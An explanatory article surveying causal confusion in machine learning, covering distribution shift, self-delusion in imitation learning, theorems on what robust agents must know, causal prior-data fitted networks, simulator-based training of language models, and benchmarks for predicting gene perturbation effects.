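P(ice cream | shorts) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

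In a cloudier town, where only 20% of shorts-wearing happens on sunny days, the same sum gives 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The sun affects appetite equally in both towns, but a model trained in the sunny one would be wrong by 48 percentage points in the cloudy one. This difference between the conditions where a model is trained and those where it is used is called a distribution shift.

Using the model to choose an action causes problems even if nobody moves to another town. Suppose half the days in the sunny town are sunny, and people there wear shorts on 80% of sunny days and 20% of other days. An ice cream seller uses the model to decide whether a campaign to get people to wear shorts would raise ice cream sales.

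| Situation in the sunny town | Chance of buying ice cream |
|---|---|
| The person chose shorts | 0.74 |
| The person chose other clothes | 0.26 |
| The seller makes the person wear shorts | 0.50 |
| The seller makes the person wear other clothes | 0.50 |

The model has learned the top two rows perfectly, but the campaign will not affect sales, because wearing shorts does not make the weather sunny. A seller who reads those rows as the results of an action will wrongly expect the campaign to nearly triple the chance of a sale.

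The 2022 argument depends on the sun being absent from the data. A model trained on weather data as well would predict purchases from the weather alone, without using the shorts. The argument's proponents expected any large body of training data to leave out important causes. They also noted that developers train models to predict and then use them to make decisions, so the model's own actions create conditions that were absent from its training data. The model may then predict poorly or, if it is confused about its goal, competently pursue the wrong thing. The proponents thought causal confusion was likely to keep models from reasoning with human concepts, less likely to keep them from understanding those concepts, and least likely to keep them from becoming highly competent.

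### Would more data help?

Training on data from both towns does not solve the problem. If half the shorts days come from each town and nothing in the data identifies the town, the prediction with the lowest error is 0.50, which is wrong by 0.24 in both. More days in the same proportions only make the estimate of 0.50 more precise. Labeling the towns would correct the predictions to 0.74 and 0.26, but the seller still could not treat either figure as the effect of a campaign. The gap between the two figures would hint at this, since a real effect of shorts on appetite probably would not vary so much between towns.

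But language models usually have more than one clue. Suppose the record also says whether the person put on sunscreen, which they do on 90% of sunny days and 10% of others. On a day with shorts and sunscreen, the best predictions are 0.88 in the sunny town and 0.65 in the cloudy one. With another clue of the same strength, they are 0.90 and 0.86, which hardly differ because the clues together nearly reveal the weather. A long text often contains many such clues, and larger models can probably make better use of them. Scale should therefore reduce errors of this kind when the text contains evidence of the hidden cause.

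Critics of the argument made a similar point, that a neural network can infer a hidden variable that would explain several correlations at once. The proponents replied that a model can hypothesise any number of hidden variables but cannot identify the right ones without labels or interventions. This hardly matters for prediction, since an inferred "sun" is useful even without a label. But it matters for action because, by the causal hierarchy theorem, other causal models with no hidden variable fit the same records of shorts, sunscreen and ice cream, and some of them imply that the campaign would work.

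Some critics also expected scale to get rid of causal confusion because false causal stories compress data badly. A model that explained shorts, sunscreen, sunburn and ice cream separately would need more parameters than one that explained them all by the sun. This is a good reason to expect large models to learn about the sun. But a model that has no data on today's weather should still use shorts to predict ice cream, so the correlation will not disappear. A well-trained model would learn both that P(ice cream | shorts) is 0.74 and that P(ice cream | do(shorts)) is 0.50, and would use the right one for each purpose. Training on prediction alone rewards using the second only where the text is about interventions.

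*The Predictive-Causal Gap* (Liu, 2026) provides only weak evidence against scaling, though it claims much stronger evidence. It reports that networks trained to predict simulated systems mostly track the surroundings instead of the system of interest, and that greater capacity cannot correct this. But the parameter values listed for the main experiment make 2,450 combinations, not the 539 reported. The theorem also concerns a learner that predicts the next value of its own summary of the data. Such a learner can summarise whatever is easiest to predict, whereas a language model has to predict every token.

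### Mistaking one's own output for evidence

A model can also learn every probability correctly and still go wrong by treating its own actions as if someone else had taken them. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog, with the prize equally likely to be in either. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside. In these records, opening either box is always followed by a prize.

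The model then takes the expert's place without knowing where the prize is. It gives each box a probability of 1/2 and picks one at random, say box 1. If it adds this choice to its history as though the expert had made it, it will conclude that the prize is in box 1 and predict a prize with certainty, although the true probability is 1/2. It would have been just as certain about box 2 if it had picked that one. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion.

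The correction is to treat the model's own choice as an intervention. For the expert, an arrow runs from the prize's location to the choice of box. Removing that arrow, as with the arrow into the barometer, leaves the probabilities of the two locations unchanged:

P(prize | do(box 1)) = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2.

The model can still learn from what it finds in the box, but not from the fact that it opened it.

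In a longer game, the error can compound. Ortega and colleagues simulated a row of five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. An imitator starts by giving each machine a 20% chance of being the best. Suppose it plays machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats this choice as one the expert made, the relative weight for machine 3 is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, against 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 for each of the others. The probability that machine 3 is the best then rises to 33%, even though it has just failed to pay. If the imitator treats the choice as an intervention, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75, and the probability falls to 8%.

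Each method ran three times for twenty rounds. Two of the three imitators that treated their own choices as evidence spent most of their time on a bad machine. All three that treated their choices as interventions tried several machines and had mostly settled on the best one by the end. Six runs are more an illustration than a test, but the calculation explains the pattern.

Each word a language model writes is an action, and the hidden factor is whatever the human writers knew or intended. Suppose a model makes a mistake in the first line of an algebra problem. In its training text, such a mistake usually came from someone who was bad at algebra, and more mistakes followed. If the model treats its own mistake as evidence that the writer is bad at algebra, it will make more mistakes too. Ortega and colleagues add that if developers train a new model on text that earlier models wrote, that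 text will reinforce the earlier models' errors.

The problem shrinks as the rest of the conversation reveals more about the task. If the user's words make the task clear, it makes little difference whether the model treats its own words as evidence or as interventions. People may have a safeguard against mistaking their own actions for evidence. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy to its sensory areas, which can then discount the sensations the movement causes. Some neuroscientists think this is why people cannot tickle themselves.

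### Learning to experiment from a record

Ortega and colleagues proposed a way to train a model that avoids self-delusion, but it requires an expert to be available during training. The model acts, the expert says what the right action would have been, and the training program adjusts the model towards the expert's answer. This does not work with recordings of an expert. If the recorded expert opened box 1 and the model picks box 2, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. A recording in which the expert opened box 2 doesn't show it either, because in that one the prize was in box 2. Even a complete set of recordings would have this problem. They concluded that, in general, demonstrations alone are not enough to train an agent to take the expert's place.

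This seems to be a problem for language models, which learn mostly from a fixed record of what people wrote. In reply to the 2022 argument, defenders of scaling said that a model could use what people have written about causation to predict what will happen when a model like itself starts to act. Reinforcement learning on real interactions could then improve its predictions. They added that people also get most of their science from books.

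Proponents of the argument accepted that models would learn to write sensibly about causation, but doubted that a reasonable amount of scaling would make them do so robustly. They doubted even more that being able to state this knowledge would change how a model reasons internally. A model could explain confounding to a student and still recommend the shorts campaign. Other critics pointed out that children drop things and see how their parents react long before they read a book, so human learning from books may depend on earlier experience of acting.

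Lampinen and colleagues tested how much an agent can learn about experimenting from recordings alone. Their simplest environment has five variables, A to E, with a new causal graph in every episode. The agent first has five steps in which it can set variables to 4 or −4 and see how the others change. It then has to make one named variable as large as possible. The agent trained without acting, by learning to predict the moves of an expert program that intervened on each variable in turn, worked out the graph from the results, and chose the best action.

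In the training graphs, D never affected E, even indirectly. In the test graphs, D was either the best variable to change to raise E or on the causal path from the best variable to E. An agent that had only memorised which variables affect which would therefore fail. The trained agents, now acting for themselves, came close to the best possible reward. Their choices also matched the expert's significantly more often than four simpler rules did. One rule repeated the experiment that had produced the highest value. Another chose the variable that had changed the target most, and reversed the direction if the change was downwards. The other two used correlations. When the agents could only observe at test time, not intervene, they could no longer do the task properly.

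In a second environment, only five of the ten variables mattered in any episode, and a cue showed the agents which five. After training, the agents experimented on exactly the right variables, even for combinations that had never appeared in the recordings, so they had learned more than a fixed sequence of moves.

These results are compatible with those of Ortega and colleagues because the experts in the two cases know different things. The expert with the boxes knows where the prize is, so its choice reveals a location that the record leaves out. Lampinen's expert initially knows no more about the graph than the agent does. It experiments in a set order and then decides from results that the agent can also see, so copying its moves gives the agent no false evidence. Some text, such as a laboratory notebook, records what someone did before knowing the answer, and some, such as a textbook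 solution, comes from someone who already knew it.

Written explanations can supply some of the causal assumptions that the rest of the training data cannot. In another of Lampinen and colleagues' environments, the agent sees objects on a screen and earns a reward for picking up the one that is unique in colour, shape or texture, depending on the episode. It can first use a "magic wand" to change objects and find out which feature counts. In one version of the training data, the rewarded object was unique in all three ways, so more of the same data could not show which feature mattered. Agents that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose the uniquely shaped object, and agents that had learned explanations about texture chose by texture.

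Lampinen and colleagues also described the experimental version in words to Chinchilla, a language model trained only on next-token prediction. The prompt contained four worked games in which only two of the three features counted, and the model then played a game in which the third did. It succeeded only when the worked games included explanations and written reasoning. The researchers had selected the worked games for good performance on the two familiar features, and the game is very small, with three objects to choose from. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a passively trained model can only repeat causal facts, since the model had to use the results of its own experiments to succeed.

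All these systems are small and have no feedback loops, and the agents had exactly one action for each way of changing each variable. Lampinen and colleagues expect that models that also learn from their own actions will generally have more robust strategies than models that learn only passively.

### What changes when the model acts during training

Reinforcement learning gives a model data that the ice cream seller lacked, namely the results of its own actions. If the seller runs the campaign on 100 days chosen at random, the model predicts sales on about 74 of them, but there will be sales on only about 50. Chance would rarely move the actual count by more than ten. Training on these outcomes lowers the model's estimate, and the model can learn the right figure for this action without a theory of causation.

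Reinforcement learning also removes the cause of self-delusion. Ortega and colleagues point out that in reinforcement learning and control engineering, the agent's actions are not part of the probabilistic model. The designer treats an action as selecting which probabilities apply, so the agent learns only from the action's effects.

Further training does not always have this benefit. If developers keep training the seller's model to predict recorded purchases, now from the cloudy town, the model will replace one correlation with another. Proponents of the 2022 argument thought this was likely for fine-tuning that kept the prediction objective. They were unsure whether a modest amount of training on a model's own actions would remove most of its causal confusion, and regarded this as the most important open question. If it took a very large amount, the training could be prohibitively expensive,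 because interactions with the world are slower and more expensive to collect than text.

The blog post *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress* argues that developers have been scaling the wrong thing, because models predict a static dataset but need to know P(X | do(A)), the result of their own actions. It concludes that scaling the right thing should bring further progress. Replies objected that reinforcement learning gets far less out of each piece of data than next-token prediction does, and that text is unusually rich because it contains abstractions people developed over centuries. One reply also noted that there is always some new method that might work, which is different from expecting the present method to keep working. That objection is fair, since the post expects progress from scaling something other than what developers have scaled so far.

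### What an agent must know to cope with change

The evidence so far concerns whether particular kinds of training produce causal knowledge. Two theorems from Google DeepMind instead assume an agent that already performs well and show what it must have learned.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a single decision, such as a diagnosis, and receives a score that depends on the decision and the state of the world. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing, and its regret is how far its average score falls short of the best possible. Someone then intervenes on the world by fixing a variable or changing its values in some regular way, or by picking one of several such changes at random. The agent is told what the change is but cannot practise under the new conditions.

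The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its score;
- the best decision depends on how probable the various states of the world are;
- the agent copes with every intervention of the kinds described, on any of the variables, including those it cannot see.

Under these assumptions, for almost all decision problems, the policies of an agent with zero regret determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that affect its score.

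In the storm model, a forecaster's bets can reveal how pressure affects storms, even if nobody asks her about it. She sees no instruments, has to bet on whether a storm will come, and scores one point for being right. She hears that someone will force the air pressure down, and that with probability q someone will also prevent any storm. The chance of a storm is then 0.8 × (1 − q), so her best bet changes from "storm" to "no storm" at q = 0.375, where this chance falls to 0.5. An observer who knows only where her bet changes can calculate P(S = 1 | do(A = 1)) = 0.5/(1 − 0.375) = 0.8. If someone instead forces the pressure up and then causes a storm with probability q, her bet changes at q = 0.444, and the same reasoning gives a 0.1 probability of a storm when only the pressure is forced up.

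An imperfect forecaster whose average score may fall short by 0.02 could switch bets when the chance of a storm is anywhere from 0.49 to 0.51, so the observer's estimate could be anywhere from 0.784 to 0.816. Doubling the allowed shortfall roughly doubles this range. Richens and Everitt prove more generally that, when regret is small, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to it. Weak causal links may be lost altogether. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

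Their example of such an agent is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received some treatment. To judge which patients are at risk without first making random decisions and watching the results, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI system with the same ability would need the same knowledge.

The theorem's "almost all" excludes finely balanced cases. For example, if a variable changes the spread of the score but not its average, the best decision never depends on it, so the agent can ignore it. The theorem also covers only causes of the score, so the forecaster doesn't need to know about barometers. The recovered model is on the intervention rung, so an agent could be perfectly robust in this sense and still be unable to answer some counterfactual questions.

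The agent must cope with every such intervention, which is a very strong requirement. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer to have learned a less complete model, but they do not prove how much less. They also expect the result to extend to agents whose decisions affect the world, which it does not yet cover.

### Agents with many goals

Most agents do act on the world. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study what such an agent must learn to pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because the world is its own best model. Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem is often cited against that view, but it shows only that a good controller can respond to each state in a fixed way, which may mean doing the same thing in every state.

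In Richens and colleagues' setting, the agent sees the full state of an environment with finitely many states, each of which it can reach from any other. A world model here means the probability P that a given action in one state leads to some other state. The agent receives goals made up of up to n steps, and its success rate on each of them is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Then its policy alone determines an estimate of every P, with an error of at most

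√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof again works by offering choices. Suppose a robot can press a button that sometimes opens a door. We let it choose between two goals, that the door opens at most k times in 50 presses or that it opens more than k times. Its first move shows which goal it chose. If, as we raise k, the robot switches to "at most k" when k reaches 35, it acts as though the door opens on about 70% of presses.

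For a transition with P = 0.5, the error bound is 0.10 if a perfect agent can handle goals of 51 steps and 0.01 if it can handle 5,001. Longer goals can make up for poor performance, so an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of 501 steps also has a bound of 0.10. For a rare event with P = 0.01, however, the bound for a perfect agent at 51 steps is 0.02. This is twice the probability itself, so the agent may know almost nothing about the event.

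Agents whose goals concern only the next moment need no world model. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that makes the best choice for every such goal whatever the transition probabilities are, so nobody could learn those probabilities from its behaviour.

Experiments tested the method in simulated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The more experience an agent had in training, the longer the goals it could handle and the more accurate the recovered model was. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell in proportion to 1/√n. The result seems to hold for agents that are good on average, at least in environments this small.

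An agent needs less causal knowledge to pursue many goals than to cope with changes to its environment. A ship's captain can plan a dry voyage if they know how today's pressure and barometer readings, together with the chosen course, predict tomorrow's weather. The captain doesn't need to know which of the two simultaneous readings causes the other. That matters only when someone tampers with one of them, as in the interventions of the 2024 theorem. Richens and colleagues suggest that agents may form a hierarchy like Pearl's hierarchy of questions, with different abilities requiring different amounts of causal knowledge.

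They also state two limits of the proof. It assumes that the agent sees everything relevant, which the ice cream seller did not. It shows that a world model can be computed from the agent's policy, but not that the agent uses one to plan. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* and *What Capable Agents Must Know*, both from early 2026, address the case where the agent is uncertain about its surroundings.

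### A requirement, not a recipe

Both theorems assume that an agent is competent and infer what it has learned. If an agent is robust enough, it has learned a causal model; if it handles enough long goals, it has learned how its environment responds to actions. To conclude that scaling produces causal models, a defender of the scaling hypothesis would also have to show that scaling produces such agents. Neither theorem addresses that, as Richens and Everitt acknowledge. Training across many environments rewards causal knowledge, but the reward does not help if the training data do not determine the causal model.

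A sceptic can therefore use the 2024 theorem too. Suppose a classifier learns from records of a disease and its symptom, then has to work after unannounced changes to either. To perform well, it would have to learn which causes which, and it cannot do so from those records without further assumptions. Where the data do not identify the cause, no amount of training on them can guarantee a robust agent. Richens and Everitt describe such tasks as containing a hidden causal discovery problem.

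The 2024 theorem also doesn't provide a way around the causal hierarchy theorem, because knowing the best decision under every intervention is already knowledge from the intervention rung. Surprisingly, this knowledge, which concerns only decisions about a single score, is enough to determine the rest of the rung.

If a capable agent needs a model of its environment anyway, developers may do better to train one directly. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the 2025 theorem as a reason to train language models to predict how an environment will respond to an agent, whether the language model serves as a separate simulator or as part of the agent.

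### What causal confusion means for forecasts

The 2022 argument has two implications for forecasts of AI progress. Many forecasts extend the trend from past scaling, and they become less certain if causal confusion limits what scaling can do. Progress could be slower, especially if removing the confusion requires large amounts of data from real interactions. But removing it could also cause a sudden jump in ability. A model may have learned most of what it needs from text and fail only because it uses correlations where it should use causes. If a small amount of further training corrected that, the model would quickly become competent in many new situations, and a trend line fitted to earlier models would not predict the improvement.

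A confused model may still be useful. Companies deploy image classifiers even though they still make absurd mistakes when someone alters a picture in a way people can barely see.

Progress since 2022 counts against forecasts that causal confusion would soon hold back practical systems. It is weaker evidence against the underlying argument, because developers also added reinforcement learning, and training on a model's own actions was the most promising remedy according to that argument. Nobody has shown that a reduction in causal confusion accounts for the gains. To test this, researchers could train some copies of a pretrained model further on recorded data and give other copies the same amount of training on the results of their own actions. They could then compare how the two groups choose between actions whose effects differ from what the correlations in the data suggest.

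## Can training on experiments and simulated causal systems remove the limit?

A model can learn from experiments without acting, because other people can run the experiments and record the results. Some researchers therefore propose to keep scaling, but to replace additional ordinary text with the results of real interventions, or with simulated systems in which a program can intervene any number of times. The causal hierarchy theorem does not rule this out, since data from the intervention rung can be enough to answer questions on that rung. But users will mostly ask about interventions that nobody has yet simulated or carried out, and a model still has to generalize to those from the cases it trained on.

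### Learning causal inference from invented tables

An analyst estimating a causal effect from a table of records usually chooses assumptions and a method that suits them, then starts again for the next table. In *Do-PFN*, Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025) trained one network to estimate effects from any small table. Do-PFN is a prior-data fitted network, which trains on millions of simulated datasets. It then takes a whole new dataset as input, much as a language model takes a prompt, without updating its parameters.

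Training repeats four steps.

1. A program draws a random causal graph with up to ten variables and gives each variable an equation. The equation adds up the variable's direct causes with random weights, applies one of three simple functions (squaring, for example) and adds noise.
2. The program runs this system without interfering and records a table of observations, with anything from ten to about 2,200 rows.
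3. It generates more individuals from the same system, notes their characteristics before treatment, sets the treatment to 0 or 1 from outside, and computes the outcome.
4. The network receives the table, one new individual's characteristics x and the treatment t, and outputs a probability distribution for the outcome.

The error is −ln q(y | do(t), x, table), where q is the probability the network gave to the outcome y that the program computed. A language model minimises the same kind of error, but here the correct answer is the outcome of an intervention. The network never receives the graph or the equations. To estimate an effect for a real person, a user enters that person's characteristics twice, once with t = 1 and once with t = 0, and subtracts the second predicted average outcome from the first. Do-PFN is very small for a foundation model. It has 7.3 million parameters and was trained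 for two days on a single graphics card.

Robertson and colleagues tested Do-PFN on six kinds of causal graph, with 100 simulated datasets for each. Its estimates of effects were significantly better than those of several common estimators, and about as good as those of a method that was given the true graph. A twin network, Dont-PFN, trained on the same simulated systems but learned to predict outcomes in the absence of intervention. It was much worse at predicting the results of interventions, so practice with tables does not explain Do-PFN's success. In one further test, nothing else in the system influenced who received the treatment, so the expected outcome was the same whether the treatment was observed or set by intervention. Ordinary prediction did about as well as Do-PFN in that test.

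These tests were lenient. The test systems used the same three functions as the training systems. For two real datasets, on smartphone sales and law-school grades, nobody knew the true effects, so the researchers simulated them from a widely accepted causal graph. The equations printed for two of the six graphs are identical and omit the treatment from the outcome's equation, presumably by mistake.

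Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues (2025), in *CausalPFN*, built a similar network on the narrower assumption that the measured characteristics include all the confounders. Their program starts from a real or synthetic table and picks some columns as characteristics and two others as the average outcomes with and without treatment. It then adds noise and assigns the treatment with a probability that depends only on the characteristics, so the assumption holds in every training table. The network outputs a distribution for the average outcome among people with given characteristics under a given treatment.

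CausalPFN had the best average rank across 310 tasks from three standard collections. *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025), which introduces a rival team's model, CausalFM, also reports the lowest error for CausalPFN on ten datasets with simulated treatments and outcomes for 4,802 real people. CausalPFN's typical error in a person's predicted effect was 0.239, compared with 0.638 for CausalFM and 0.857 for Do-PFN. The best conventional estimator had an error of 0.519, and the simplest, which fits one model of the outcome with the treatment as an input, had an error of 1.191. Do-PFN may have done poorly because these people had 58 recorded characteristics and it had trained on systems of at most ten variables.

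CausalPFN does well where its assumption holds. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) compares the networks in several settings, and the table below gives the errors for two of them. In the back-door setting, the measured variables include all the confounders. In the front-door setting, a hidden factor confounds treatment and outcome, but the treatment affects the outcome only through a measured variable.

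| Method | Error, back-door | Error, front-door |
|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 0.208 | 0.485 |
| CausalFM | 0.233 | 0.551 |
| Do-PFN | 0.360 | 0.368 |
| Predictive network with a back-door estimator | 0.143 | – |
| Neural network with the front-door formula | – | 0.227 |

The errors of CausalPFN and CausalFM more than double from the first column to the second. Do-PFN, whose training systems included hidden confounders, does about equally well in both. But the lowest error in each column comes from an ordinary predictive network combined with a formula that an analyst chose for that setting. Many evaluations would not reveal this pattern. *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026), for example, simulates realistic studies, but only ones in which every confounder is measured.

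### Where the assumptions enter

A network of this kind approximates an average over all the causal models M that its simulator can produce:

p(y | do(x), data) = Σ p(y | do(x), M) p(M | data), summed over all M.

The first factor is the answer under model M. The second is the posterior probability of M, which is proportional to the prior (how often the simulator produces M) times the probability of the data under M. Observations affect the overall answer only through the second factor.

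Take the two supplement models again, in which either temperament alone determines who is healthy (Y = U) or the supplement does (Y = X). Suppose the simulator produces each of them half the time. Since no number of records can tell them apart, the odds stay at 1 to 1. If everyone has to take the supplement, the chance of being healthy is 0.5 under the first model and 1 under the second, so the network's ideal answer is

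P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1), data) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75.

Training a larger network on more simulations would only bring its answer closer to 0.75, which is not the true value under either model. That number depends on what share of the simulator's supplements work. If nine in ten worked, the answer would be 0.95, and if one in ten did, it would be 0.55.

The forecast of 0.75 is well calibrated over many systems drawn from this simulator, because 75% of the people required to take the supplement will be healthy. But an official deciding on one supplement is dealing with only one of those systems, and the forecast will be off by 25 percentage points whichever system it is.

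Balazadeh and colleagues prove that, as the table grows, the ideal estimate converges on the truth for almost every system the simulator can produce if and only if observations of those systems determine the outcome in question. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) uses the term "observational equivalence class" for a set of systems that no observations can distinguish. More data reveal which class the true system belongs to, but the prior determines the relative weights of the systems within that class.

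CausalPFN meets the condition because its simulator leaves out hidden confounders. Given the supplement records and no other characteristics, such a network excludes Y = U, and its ideal answer is 1. This answer is right if the supplement works but off by 1/2 if it doesn't. Stith and colleagues, who are otherwise enthusiastic about these networks, describe the assumption of no hidden confounding as untestable in practice.

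Do-PFN keeps more of the uncertainty. When a hidden factor made the effect unidentifiable, it predicted a wide range of outcomes, and its intervals contained the true outcome about as often as they should. It also predicted outcomes better than its competitors in this case. Robertson and colleagues suggest that the data can still contain causal traces that narrow the possibilities. This is plausible for their simulated systems, because limits on the form of the equations can make an effect partly or wholly recoverable. The traces help with real data only if the equations behind the data have a similar form, and they accept that the network's usefulness depends critically on how well the simulator matches reality. A simulator also can't cover every possible system, since ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ causal graphs and even millions of training systems include almost none of them.

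Someone could also ask for a range instead of a single number. *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (2026) describes a network trained to give such ranges, with a prior that allows every causal model with discrete variables. For the supplement, the correct range is 0.5 to 1, and the official learns more about the state of the evidence from that range than from 0.75.

Experimental results can change the odds when more records cannot. The earlier experiment, in which all ten people who took the supplement were healthy a year later, would raise the answer from 0.75 to 0.9995. If even one of them had not been healthy, Y = X would be impossible and the answer would drop to 0.5.

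### Practice problems for language models

Simulated systems can also serve as exercises for a language model. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) had GPT-5 write structural causal models as short Python programs. GPT-5 started with one variable and added others one at a time, up to ten. For each new variable, it named the direct causes and effects, then wrote the code. A conventional program rejected any result that contained a causal loop, failed to run, or let one hidden factor affect two variables. Working in small steps matters, because GPT-5 got only half of a set of twenty-variable systems right when it had to write each in one go.

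Most of the variables have meaningless four-letter names, so a model cannot rely on what it has read. The researchers find the answer to an intervention question by changing the program and running it. For a counterfactual, they run the changed program with every setting of the hidden factors that fits the observed values. If this gives several answers, they accept any of them, so a model does not need to know which is most probable.

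They used these questions to train Qwen2.5-3B, an open language model with 3 billion parameters. The model wrote out solutions, the researchers kept the correct ones, and further training made such solutions more likely. The systems grew from two variables to eight during training. With the same 64,800 questions, this order worked better than training only on the smallest systems or only on the largest.

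| Model | Systems with meaningless names | Systems with medical terms |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, before training | 14.7% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, after training | 39.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no such training | 22.5% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, no such training | 25.8% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.5, no such training | 44.7% | 60.9% |

The scores are low partly because a model has to get every variable in the system right. After training, the small model overtook Qwen2.5-7B, which has more than twice as many parameters. On the medical systems, which were not in its training data, it still scored below the newer Qwen3-4B, a model of similar size that had not been trained with simulators.

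The gains carried over from code to English. Training on code raised average accuracy across the ten sizes from 12% to 31% for medical systems described in prose. Training on English descriptions of the meaningless systems raised it only to 19%, and training on code and then English raised it to 34%. On problems adapted from school mathematics, accuracy rose from 23% to 36% on counterfactuals, but only from 14% to 16% on interventions. On three textbook causal graphs, the model improved but still failed most of the time, with accuracy rising from 4% to 15.5% on Asia and from 1% to 5.5% on a transport survey graph.

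Astorga and colleagues also counted how often at least one of several attempts was right. Training raised this measure only slightly, from 22% to 23.5% on Asia and from 59.5% to 62.3% on the mathematics problems. On these outside tests, the training seems mainly to have made the model more reliable on questions it could already answer occasionally.

As with Do-PFN, the gains depended heavily on which systems the simulator tended to produce. When a simple program generated the training systems, using the same logical rule for every mechanism, average accuracy on counterfactuals in the outside tests rose from 10.8% to only 11.2% with one rule and 12.0% with another. Training on GPT-5's more varied systems raised it to 18.2%.

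A model can apparently generate its own training data. Qwen2.5-7B improved about as much when trained on causal systems it had written itself as when trained on GPT-5's. On counterfactuals about five variables, for instance, its accuracy rose from 19.5% to 29.5% with its own systems and to 29.2% with GPT-5's. Training data of this kind are therefore not limited to what people have written, but Astorga and colleagues tested only one round of self-improvement and expect the variety of the systems to set a limit at some point.

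The prompt for each of these questions describes the whole causal system. Training on them improves a model's ability to work out consequences from known equations, which the causal hierarchy theorem does not rule out, but gives it no practice in discovering the equations from data. Astorga and colleagues also caution that higher scores do not show that the model has an internal causal model.

### Turning genes up and down

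Cell biologists perform real interventions in large numbers. They can use the gene-editing technology CRISPR to turn a chosen gene up or down, which they call a perturbation, and then measure the expression of thousands of other genes, meaning the amount of RNA the cell makes from each. In Pearl's notation, they are measuring the effects of do(gene). Several groups have trained foundation models on expression data from millions of single cells, most of them unperturbed. Two of these groups claimed that their models, scGPT and scFoundation, could predict the effects of perturbations.

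Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders tested five of these foundation models and two other deep-learning models in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (2025). Their first dataset came from an experiment that increased the expression of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes. They trained the models further on all the single-gene perturbations and half of the pairs, then used them to predict the effects of perturbing the other 62 pairs.

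The models were compared with a simple rule that adds the effects of changing each gene alone. If a gene's expression is 5 in untouched cells, 6 when gene A is made more active and 5.5 when gene B is, the rule predicts 6.5 when both are. These values are logarithms, so adding the effects is equivalent to multiplying the changes in raw expression. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this rule, even though it uses no data on pairs of genes changed together.

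The additive rule is hard to beat on average because it is nearly always about right. Only 5,035 of 124,000 combinations of a perturbed pair and a measured gene, or 4%, clearly departed from it. These exceptions are the main scientific reason for perturbing two genes at once, and the additive rule misses all of them. But the deep-learning models were no better at finding them than a rule that assumes perturbing a pair changes nothing.

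A second task was to predict the effects of perturbing single genes that the training experiments had not perturbed. None of the deep-learning models consistently beat a simple linear model, or even always predicting the average result of the training perturbations. The most accurate method was also linear, but it used perturbation data from another type of cell. Information that the foundation models had extracted from their large collections of cells was only slightly more useful than random numbers.

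This is the study's best evidence for training on experiments, since data about interventions helped while a far larger amount of mostly observational data barely did. The evidence is limited, however, because the successful method already had results for the same perturbations in another cell type, and it did better on genes that behave similarly in both types. Transferring known experimental results to a new setting is easier than predicting the effects of a perturbation that nobody has tried anywhere. The study covers four datasets, all from laboratory cell lines. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues invited the models' developers to check the code.

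### Which yardstick?

Part of the disagreement is about which baselines a model should be compared with. GEARS, one of the seven models, uses a graph of known relations between genes. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* reported in 2023 that GEARS outperformed the alternatives on genes whose perturbation was absent from its training data. The alternatives were a rule that predicts no change, a method that passes effects along an inferred gene network, and an older deep-learning model called CPA. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues point out that CPA's designers never meant it to predict unseen perturbations, so it was a weak baseline.

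Other studies have reached similar conclusions with baselines that are harder to beat. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, a study from the drug company Pfizer, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) found that a simple method beat the best deep-learning models. On ten datasets, *Systema* found that averages of earlier perturbation results did about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT.

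The choice of measure is harder to settle. Suppose that almost any perturbation stresses a cell and raises the expression of the same fifty genes. A forecast of the average response will then score well on any measure of change from untouched cells, even though it contains no information about the specific gene perturbed. A model that has learned a little about that gene could have a larger total error than this forecast but score better on a measure that first subtracts the shared response. *Systema* aims to separate the shared response from the effects specific to each perturbation. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, cites several newer benchmarks with measures on which foundation models perform better, and concludes that "the jury is still out". It recommends choosing the measure to suit the intended use. For example, a laboratory that can test only twenty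 gene pairs out of a thousand mainly needs the most interesting pairs ranked at the top, and the average error over all pairs matters less.

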